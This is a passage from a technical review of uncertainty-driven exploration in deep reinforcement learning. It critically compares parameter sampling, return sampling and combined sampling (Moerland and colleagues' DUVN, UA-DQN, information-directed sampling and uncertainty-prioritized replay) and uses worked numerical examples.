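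The variation of μ across masks cannot propagate the missing variance from the next state to the current one either. The agent draws the masks for the two states independently, so the squared loss favors a μ that does not vary across masks, as in the two-state example.

The two terms in the DUVN therefore behave almost opposite to their labels. The dropout variance, meant to measure uncertainty from limited data, does not necessarily shrink as data accumulate, while the learned σ, meant to measure the spread of returns, shrinks whether or not the returns vary.

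The agent that sampled only parameters had no σ and trained on only the first half of the loss, so it passed back no uncertainty. Moerland and colleagues describe its uncertainty as local and say they had found no method for passing back only the uncertainty about the mean. O'Donoghue and colleagues were working on such a method at the same time. The agents in the experiments therefore differed both in the kind of uncertainty they used and in whether they passed uncertainty back, which the other two did.

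### The 2017 experiments

The main test was the random chain, where the correct action varies from state to state. Moerland and colleagues ran each agent five times at several chain lengths and compared the three variants of Thompson sampling with an epsilon-greedy agent with ε fixed at 0.05. The epsilon-greedy agent learned nothing, even on the shortest chain. All three variants explored successfully, and combined sampling did best.

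All three variants had trouble at length 100. They still found the reward in some episodes, so Moerland and colleagues suspected unstable learning more than poor exploration.

Epsilon-greedy also succeeded on the ordered chain, where the same action is always correct, but the Thompson sampling agents did better, especially on longer chains.

The last experiments used tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. The tasks included CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft, and MountainCar. The Thompson sampling agents learned good policies on every task and were never clearly worse than epsilon-greedy, which was somewhat unstable on CartPole and LunarLander. But none of these tasks showed a gain like the one on the random chain.

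Moerland and colleagues suggested that the Gym tasks were too easy to explore. To measure how easy each task was, they ran a uniformly random policy on it for 50,000 episodes and computed the entropy of the returns, which is low when nearly all episodes end with the same result. In a 10-state chain, 511 of every 512 random episodes return 0, so the entropy is about 0.014 nats, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin.

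MountainCar doesn't fit this explanation well. Every random episode there returns −200, so by this measure it is at least as hard as the chain. But the agent receives a penalty of 1 at every step, which makes actions it has tried look worse than untried ones if the initial estimates are near zero, and the chain's rewards don't have this effect. Moerland and colleagues also note that the measure misses tasks in which a small early reward distracts the agent from a larger one.

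They did not claim that sampling always helps. An agent that tracks uncertainty first checks every part of the environment, so a less careful agent can do better where rewards come quickly. They also found dropout unstable and tedious to tune in some experiments, and proposed trying other approximate posteriors.

### Problems with the comparison

The large gap between epsilon-greedy and the other agents on the random chain is probably real, but epsilon-greedy was a weak baseline. With ε = 0.05 and two actions, the agent departs from its greedy choice 2.5% of the time. On a 10-state chain, it must choose correctly in nine states to reach the end. If its estimates favor the wrong action in three of them, it reaches the end about once in 75,000 episodes, while a uniformly random agent does so once in 512. This is a rough illustration because the greedy choices change during training, but a random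 agent would have been a useful second baseline.

The ranking among the three variants is much less certain, for several reasons.

The agent that sampled only parameters used dropout with a keep probability of 0.75, while the combined agent used 0.90. For a keep probability p, the variance of a unit's output relative to its squared mean is (1 − p)/p, which is 0.33 for the first agent and 0.11 for the second. Combined sampling may have done better because it added return draws, because it had a third as much dropout noise, or because it passed some uncertainty back.

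All agents drew a new sample at each step. Parameter sampling could have avoided this by keeping one mask for a whole episode, but Moerland and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that return sampling has no equivalent fix.

Keeping the mask would only partly help combined sampling. Suppose that under the current mask the correct action's mean is 0.3 higher than the wrong one's in every state. An agent that samples only parameters then always completes the chain. If it also samples returns with σ = 0.1, it chooses correctly 98.3% of the time in each state, and its chance of completing the chain is 86% at length 10 and 18% at length 100. With σ = 0.3, those chances fall to 8% and about 2 in a trillion.

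Moerland and colleagues measured performance while the agents were still sampling, though they mention acting on the mean as an alternative. Sampling during evaluation can greatly lower the success rate on a long chain. An agent that has learned the right action everywhere but still picks the wrong one 1% of the time completes the 100-state chain in only 37% of episodes. If the epsilon-greedy curves were also measured with exploration on, that agent would have succeeded in only 8% of episodes at that length, even with perfect estimates. Some of the failures at length 100 could therefore come from sampling noise in agents that had already solved the task.

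**One-step SARSA.** Each update looks only one step ahead, so after a first success the reward moves back one state at a time. A reward at the end of a 100-state chain needs 99 rounds of updates to reach the start, unless the updates happen to run in reverse order. Only the MountainCar agents used longer returns, with a trace parameter of λ = 0.9. SARSA also learns the value of the exploring policy, so each variant's noise affected its training targets.

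Moerland and colleagues report average learning curves over five runs, without a table of scores. Five runs are enough to establish a very large difference, but a smaller one could easily be due to chance. If one agent solved the chain in all five runs and another in none, the probability of such a split by chance would be 0.4%. If one solved it in four runs and the other in two, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance 26% of the time.

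Every task had deterministic transitions and rewards, so the experiments could not show the main weakness of combined sampling, which is that it keeps preferring actions with noisy returns.

### Later tests

Moerland and colleagues' 2018 follow-up dropped parameter sampling and the combined agent, so it did not replicate the earlier comparison. It also left open how return uncertainty and parameter uncertainty are connected. Other studies have tested parts of the comparison.

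The closest test is by Charpentier and colleagues, who compared parameter sampling with return sampling but did not test combined sampling. Like the DUVN, one of their agents used dropout and output a mean and a standard deviation for each action. They ran each comparison five times on CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm. Parameter sampling learned from significantly less data. Return sampling earned low and unstable rewards, and still did when they replaced dropout with an ensemble or with a network that outputs a distribution over the mean and standard deviation.

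These results look worse for return sampling than those from 2017, although both studies include CartPole and LunarLander. One likely reason is that Charpentier and colleagues trained σ with a Gaussian likelihood, which keeps it wide as long as the targets vary, whereas the 2017 loss lets it shrink. They also do not describe passing σ back from the next state, so their σ mostly reflects errors in predicting the DQN target, not the spread of whole returns. The study is therefore strong evidence against sampling from that σ but weaker evidence against the DUVN.

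A second experiment shows that sampling during evaluation can hurt an agent's performance. Charpentier and colleagues trained all agents with epsilon-greedy exploration and changed only the rule for choosing actions afterward. In test environments with altered states, actions or dynamics, agents that sampled returns did significantly worse than agents that sampled parameters. Their training was identical, so the difference came from acting on the samples. The study also confirmed the problem with dropout, whose estimate of parameter uncertainty did not fall during training as it should have.

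Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024), in *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration*, criticize the DUVN. They argue that an agent that samples parameters and then seeks actions with widely spread returns takes excessive risks, because that spread does not shrink during training. Their agent learns a return distribution that includes parameter uncertainty and takes the action for which the mean minus the variance is highest.

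Over 10 runs on two Atari games with sparse rewards and a highway driving simulator, the method earned more reward than three competitors. One explored with parameter uncertainty, one with return uncertainty and one with a weighted sum of the two. None of the three sampled parameters and then returns, so the experiment did not test the DUVN. The driving task also penalizes unsafe driving, which favors a cautious agent. The agent using only parameter uncertainty did much worse on that task.

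### Whether the learned spread is real

Combined sampling also assumes that the spread a network learns reflects an actual spread in returns. Prasad (2026) tested this in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* for three common distributional agents (QR-DQN, C51 and IQN) on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games with random elements.

For each state, Prasad took the two actions with the highest means, computed the Wasserstein distance between their learned distributions, and subtracted the difference between their means. The result is 0 if one distribution is at least as good as the other at every quantile. If one action always returns 0.5 and the other returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the result is 0.5, and a cautious agent would choose differently from a risk-seeking one.

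To check these gaps, Prasad restarted the game from saved copies of each state, forced one of the two actions, and followed the agent's greedy policy to the end. Repeating this 2,000 times per action gave the actual return distributions.

The check refuted between 66% and 84% of QR-DQN's largest gaps, depending on the game, and confirmed none of the 735 gaps tested. The correlation between learned and actual gaps was close to zero in all three games. When the learned gaps were shuffled among the states, the check refuted 81% of the largest ones, compared with 79% before shuffling. The network was therefore no better than chance at identifying the states where the risks differed.

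The check does detect real differences. It confirmed 97% of the gaps in a control task where the agent repeatedly chose between a fixed reward and a gamble with the same mean. Training ensembles did not fix the problem on MinAtar.

In combined sampling, the return draw can therefore favor an action because of spread that does not exist in the environment. The audit did not include Gaussian networks with dropout, and it compared the shapes of two distributions, not their overall widths. It also measured returns under the greedy policy, while the 2017 argument concerns the spread that an exploring policy creates. But Prasad found that the false gaps were already present early in training, when an agent depends most on exploration.

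### What a fair rerun would need

A new comparison could train the same network for every agent, with both random parameters and a return distribution, and change only how the agent chooses actions. One agent would sample neither, one only the parameters, one only the returns, and one both. Using the same dropout rate for every agent would remove one confounding factor, but an ensemble with fixed prior functions would be better because its spread narrows with data. The cross-entropy loss would let σ propagate back the variance that the 2017 loss drops.

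The agents should also start with the same σ. In 2018, Moerland and colleagues added 1 to the initial standard deviation, and a large initial σ accounts for much of the exploration on the chain. Agents that sample parameters should run in two versions, one that draws new parameters at every step and one that draws them once per episode. Evaluating the agents separately, with each acting on its mean, would show what they have learned.

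Later studies provide suitable tests. *Successor Uncertainties* (Janz et al.) used essentially the same random chain, with five runs per length. It reported the median number of episodes needed to learn the best policy, marked the lengths at which some or all runs failed within 5,000 episodes, and plotted a uniformly random agent for comparison. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) extended the test to 25 lengths between 10 and 250. Five runs per length would still be too few to rank similar agents, since even distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 40% one takes about 25 runs per agent.

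The rerun also needs a noisy version of the chain, for example with a decoy action that ends the episode with a random payoff averaging zero. If combined sampling still won on the deterministic chain but kept choosing the decoy on the noisy one, this would support Moerland and colleagues' restriction to deterministic environments. If its lead disappeared once all agents had the same dropout rate, the 2017 ranking would have come from differences in dropout rate.

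## Learning both uncertainties but exploring on one

Combined sampling merges the two uncertainties into one number per action. An agent can instead learn both but explore only on parameter uncertainty. The spread of returns then serves a separate purpose, which varies by method.

### Returns as the likelihood

Tang and Agrawal (2018), in *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, draw one set of network parameters θ, compute each action's return distribution Z_θ(s,a), and take the action with the highest mean return, without sampling any returns. They use the full distribution only in training, as the likelihood, which is the probability that a given θ assigns to the returns in the data.

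The agent draws θ from a distribution q, and training adjusts q to minimize

E[−Σ log Z_θ(xᵢ)] − H(q)

where the xᵢ are sampled returns, the average runs over draws of θ from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q, which is larger for a wider distribution. The first term favors parameters that fit the returns, and the entropy term keeps q from collapsing to a single point. With a flat prior, Σ log Z_θ(xᵢ) is the log of the posterior up to a constant, so the objective equals the divergence KL(q, posterior) up to a constant. If the posterior belongs to the family that q comes from, training with enough steps finds it.

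In the Gaussian bandit this can be checked by hand. Let an action have n payoffs with average m and known noise σ, and let q be N(μ, v). Leaving out constants, the objective is

n(v + (μ − m)²)/(2σ²) − ½ log v

which is smallest at μ = m and v = σ²/n. This is the exact posterior, so the method reduces to ordinary Thompson sampling. The noise controls how quickly the posterior narrows but adds nothing to the draw.

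The practical version is narrower than the framework. It gives every return distribution the same fixed σ, so the network learns only the mean and cannot represent one action's returns as noisier than another's. It also draws separate parameters for the next state when it computes a training target. As in the two-state example, independent draws prevent the network from passing parameter uncertainty back to earlier states.

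In the experiments, the agent started near one end of a chain of N states, with a reward of 0.001 at the near end and 1 at the far end. All agents solved the chain with 10 states. With 50 states, DQN made no progress, and Tang and Agrawal's agent learned faster than NoisyNet, a DQN with learned random noise on its weights. With 100 states, neither DQN nor NoisyNet made progress, while Tang and Agrawal's agent still did, though less reliably than Bootstrapped DQN. Moving right, toward the far end, was always correct, so a network could succeed by learning to pick the same action in every state. This probably explains how the agent coped with long chains even though it drew new parameters at every step.

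Tang and Agrawal also removed most of the rewards from three standard control tasks. In sparse MountainCar, the agent received a reward only for reaching the goal. Their agent reached it regularly from early in training, while DQN and NoisyNet rarely or never did. Their agent also learned much faster on sparse versions of CartPole and Acrobot.

Each curve averages five runs, with settings chosen by a fairly exhaustive search. The search for σ covered values from 0.1 to 10⁻⁸, and both σ and the starting width of q were critical to performance. The spread of returns would not span seven orders of magnitude, so in practice σ set the amount of exploration.

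### Splitting the variance with two networks

Clements and colleagues built an agent that learns the spread of returns and keeps it separate, the uncertainty-aware DQN (UA-DQN). Their split of the total variance, described in the previous section, requires averages over many parameter draws. UA-DQN approximates it with only two networks, A and B, which each output N quantiles y₁ … y_N of the return:

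parameter variance ≈ ½ × average over i of (yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B))²

return variance ≈ covariance over i of yᵢ(A) and yᵢ(B)

If A and B are independent draws from the posterior, the squared difference between them averages twice the posterior variance, hence the factor of ½. The covariance reflects only the pattern across quantiles that the two networks share, because their errors are unrelated. The variance of a single network's quantiles also includes that network's errors, so on average it overstates the spread of returns.

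Suppose the networks output four quantiles for one action:

| Quantile | Network A | Network B | Squared difference | Product of deviations from each network's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | (−2)(−2) = 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | (−1)(0) = 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | (1)(0) = 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | (2)(2) = 4 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |

The parameter variance is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the return variance, estimated as the covariance between the two networks' quantiles, is 2. The variances of each network's quantiles are 2.5 and 2.0. Their average, 2.25, is 0.25 higher than the covariance because it includes some of the disagreement between the networks.

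UA-DQN then gives each action the score

μ − λ√(return variance) + ξ√(β × parameter variance)

and takes the action with the highest score. The mean μ comes from a third network, ξ is a standard Gaussian draw for each action, λ sets the aversion to risk, and β sets the amount of exploration.

Let μ be 3.5 and β be 0.2 in the example, and suppose the only other action always returns 3. With λ = 0, the score has a standard deviation of 0.39, so the agent takes the uncertain action 90% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the average score falls to 2.79 and the agent takes it 30% of the time. If the agent instead drew from a Gaussian with the total variance of 2.75, as in combined sampling, it would take the uncertain action 62% of the time. Once the agent has enough data to remove the parameter variance, it always takes the better action under UA-DQN with λ = 0, but still does so only 64% of the time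 under combined sampling.

Clements and colleagues tested the risk penalty on a small grid where the agent could walk along a cliff edge or take a longer, safe path. On the edge, wind had a 5% chance of blowing the agent off. The edge path had an expected return of 4.8 and the safe path always returned 4. Over 30 runs, agents with λ = 0.5 learned to take the safe path. Those that used a single network's variance overestimated the risk, took longer to identify the safe path, and fell more often during training than those that used the covariance.

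The main experiment used the five MinAtar games, with ten runs of 5 million steps per agent. UA-DQN did significantly better than QR-DQN, which did better than DQN and Bootstrapped DQN. UA-DQN and QR-DQN differ only in how they choose actions, so the gain came from exploration. But λ was 0 in these runs, so the return variance had no effect on the agent's choices. The result supports exploring on parameter variance but does not show that also estimating return variance is useful in these games.

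Even at the end of training, UA-DQN took a non-greedy action 10–20% of the time. Clements and colleagues take this as evidence that UA-DQN chose good moments to explore, since QR-DQN got worse when epsilon-greedy made it explore more. But UA-DQN could also have kept taking non-greedy actions because its networks still disagreed as their training targets moved, or because some actions had nearly equal value.

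Networks A and B estimate only local uncertainty about the current training target, not uncertainty about the whole return. The agent also draws ξ afresh at every step, so it cannot follow one plan across steps, and the limit that Janz and colleagues proved for independent draws applies.

The two-network estimate is reliable only if the errors of different quantiles within a network are unrelated. With 50 unrelated Gaussian errors, the estimated parameter variance is typically off by about 20%. If all quantiles in a network share the same error, the estimate is less than a tenth of the true value about a quarter of the time. Clements and colleagues found that the errors were strongly correlated in a network with 10 units per layer and much less correlated with 100 units.

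### Return variance as a cost of information

Thompson sampling ignores how much the agent would learn from trying an action. *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (Kirschner and Krause, 2018) studies bandits in which some actions give noisier payoffs than others. In its simplest example, every action has a low-noise copy and a high-noise copy with the same mean payoff. The two copies have the same value under any parameter draw, so Thompson sampling doesn't favor either. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 for one copy and 1 for the other, trying the low-noise copy once is as informative as trying the high-noise copy 100 times.

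In a more extreme case, a linear bandit includes a few noiseless actions, none of which is the best. Trying each of these once would reveal all the parameters, but Thompson sampling never takes them because they are not the best under any parameter draw.

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, makes this trade-off explicit. In the deterministic form that Kirschner and Krause analyze, the agent takes the action with the smallest ratio

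Δ(a)²/I(a)

where Δ is a cautious estimate of the regret of the action and I is the information it provides. Regret in one round is the square root of this ratio times the information gained. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, total regret is therefore at most the square root of the summed ratios times the total information. The total information grows slowly in well-behaved problems, so keeping the ratios small keeps the regret low.

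Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the rule to deep Q-learning. The ten heads of a Bootstrapped DQN provide a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each action value. The regret estimate is the highest μ + λσ among all actions minus the action's own μ − λσ. The information is

I(a) = log(1 + σ²/ρ²)

where ρ² is the variance of the action's return distribution divided by the average of that variance over all actions. A separate C51 head learns the distribution. Information is high when the agent knows little about the mean and the returns are not very noisy.

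Suppose action A has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.1, action B has μ = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, and λ is 0.1, the value used in the Atari experiments. The highest upper value is 1.01, so the regret estimates are 0.02 for A and 0.11 for B.

| Case | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is quiet (ρ² = 0.25), A is noisy (ρ² = 1.75) | 0.070 | 0.017 | B |
| B is noisy (ρ² = 1.75), A is quiet (ρ² = 0.25) | 0.010 | 0.091 | A |

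Thompson sampling with the same means and standard deviations would take B 46% of the time in both cases.

Nikolov and colleagues tested two versions on 55 Atari games. DQN-IDS uses a constant ρ², while C51-IDS uses the learned return variance. The scores are percentages of a human player's score after 200 million frames:

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN | 139% | 553% |
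| C51 | 178% | 721% |
| DQN-IDS | 187% | 757% |
| QR-DQN | 193% | 888% |
| IQN | 218% | 1,048% |
| C51-IDS | 253% | 1,058% |

DQN-IDS and Bootstrapped DQN have the same architecture but different optimizers and exploration rules, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the exploration rule. Comparing DQN-IDS with C51-IDS is more informative because the C51 head did not affect the training of the shared layers, and both agents acted on the average of the ten heads during evaluation. The higher scores of C51-IDS therefore come almost entirely from using return variance in exploration. The new agents' scores are averages of three runs, while the reference scores for C51, QR-DQN and IQN come from a single run.

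The gains did not extend to the games with the rarest rewards. Both versions scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. C51-IDS scored 150 in Private Eye, compared with 15,095 for C51, and 496 in Venture, compared with 1,520 for C51.

The rule also breaks down as an action's noise approaches zero, because the information gained from that action grows without limit and the agent may keep choosing it. Nikolov and colleagues therefore kept ρ² at or above 0.25. Removing this floor changed the mean score by only 23 percentage points.

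Clements and colleagues object that the variance of a single learned return distribution is unreliable in unfamiliar states, where it also reflects the network's errors. This would matter most where the agent has most to learn. With σ² = 0.5, for example, an error that raises ρ² from 0.25 to 0.75 cuts the estimated information from 1.10 to 0.51.

A second difficulty is that information-directed sampling uses return variance in the opposite way from what Moerland and colleagues proposed for deterministic environments. Their agent is drawn to actions with a wide spread of returns, while information-directed sampling treats that spread as noise and discourages the agent from trying those actions. C51 reduces the conflict because it trains on the best next action, which excludes most of the spread caused by exploratory choices.

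Researchers often do not separate the environment's randomness from the policy's. For instance, *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026), a paper on curbing overestimated values, counts random rewards, random transitions and the policy's randomness as aleatoric uncertainty.

### Whether the split survives bootstrapping

Most methods for separating the two uncertainties come from supervised learning, where the targets are fixed. In reinforcement learning, bootstrapped targets change as the policy improves. Charpentier and colleagues tested how well four methods work with changing targets, on the same three tasks where they compared parameter sampling with return sampling. The methods were dropout, ensembles, deep kernel learning and a posterior network. Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features and gives only a single uncertainty. A posterior network estimates how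 common a state's features are in the training data and treats the result as a number of observations.

They checked whether parameter uncertainty fell during training and whether it was high for states made of pure noise:

| Method | Uncertainty fell during training | Detected noise states |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | No | Poorly |
| Ensemble | No | Poorly |
| Deep kernel learning | No | Well |
| Posterior network | Yes | Well |

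The estimated parameter uncertainty rose or failed to settle for every method except the posterior network. One likely reason is that returns in CartPole grow as the agent improves, so a constant relative disagreement between networks grows in absolute terms. The posterior network's advantage comes partly from its design, which bases uncertainty on how familiar a state is. But parameter sampling also beat return sampling with dropout and ensembles, so an agent can benefit from a separate estimate of parameter uncertainty even when that estimate doesn't shrink as it should.

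Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar view. They acknowledge that bootstrapping and changing targets introduce errors into the estimates of parameter uncertainty, but find that even biased estimates help exploration. Their agent separates the two uncertainties as UA-DQN does, with an ensemble of quantile heads replacing the two auxiliary networks. It seeks out states where the heads disagree.

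It was the first value-based method to match the best results on both Procgen and Crafter, two benchmarks that generate a new environment for each episode or level. Separating the two uncertainties is particularly relevant there because the same observation can have different values in different environments. An agent that cannot tell which environment it is in faces a spread of returns that more visits do not remove.

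*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses the same split to decide which stored transitions to train on, while the agent still explores with epsilon-greedy. The usual method replays transitions with large prediction errors more often, which favors noisy transitions even after the network has learned their mean. The new priority is

½ log(1 + E/A)

where A is the return variance and E is the parameter variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the training target. For a Gaussian belief with variance E and an observation with noise variance A, this is exactly the reduction in entropy from one observation.

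The distance term accounts for errors that all the heads share. If every head predicts 0 where the target is 1, the parameter variance is 0 although every head is wrong. But the term also makes E depend on noise. The Atari agent computes E as the average squared gap between a target quantile and a predicted quantile, minus A. If the network has perfectly learned a return distribution with variance s², the squared gap between two independent draws from it averages 2s², and subtracting A = s² leaves E = s² instead of 0. The priority is then about 0.35 for any noise level. The method no longer favors noisier transitions, but E does not fall to 0 as parameter uncertainty should.

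The researchers directly tested the split between the two uncertainties only in a problem without bootstrapping. They trained 50 quantile models on samples from a Gaussian and compared the models' disagreement with the exact posterior variance. Both fell towards zero but at different rates, and the researchers rescaled training time in the plot to show the match. The estimated return variance was slightly too low because a limited set of quantiles misses the tails. For example, four evenly spaced quantiles of a standard Gaussian have a variance of only 0.71.

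In a bandit with five actions of equal mean and increasing noise, the new priority gave more accurate estimates than prediction error did and nearly matched a priority based on the true error. It also sped up learning in a grid with noisy rewards near the start and a large reward at the end. On 57 Atari games, with three runs each, an ensemble using the new priority had a higher median score than an otherwise identical one using prediction error. Using E alone as the priority did not give satisfactory results, so the gain depended on dividing by the return variance.

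### Networks and tuning

| Method | What the agent trains | Main additional settings |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and Agrawal | One network with a mean and a width for every weight | Starting width, σ |
| UA-DQN | One value network and two auxiliary networks | β, λ, prior scale and noise scale for the auxiliary networks |
| C51-IDS | Ten value heads and a C51 head on shared layers | λ, lower limit on ρ² |
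| Uncertainty-prioritized replay | Ten quantile heads on shared layers | Number of heads, priority exponent |

Sharing layers keeps the extra computing time moderate on a GPU. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* reports that, on the game Pong, an ensemble of quantile heads took 12% longer per iteration than a single QR-DQN on a GPU, but 60% longer on a CPU. UA-DQN, by contrast, needs three separate networks.

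The additional settings are harder to compare because the studies tuned them to different degrees. Clements and colleagues chose β from three values on Breakout, then used it for all five games. Nikolov and colleagues tried only two values each for λ, the constant ρ² and the target network's update interval. The replay study chose its learning rate, an optimizer constant and the priority exponent based on average scores on five Atari games.

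Some settings also depend on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards become ten times larger, σ in Tang and Agrawal's method has to grow tenfold to keep the same meaning. In C51-IDS, σ² grows a hundredfold while the normalized ρ² stays the same, which can change the agent's action. Dividing σ² by the unnormalized return variance would avoid this, but Nikolov and colleagues found that the normalized version worked better on Atari.
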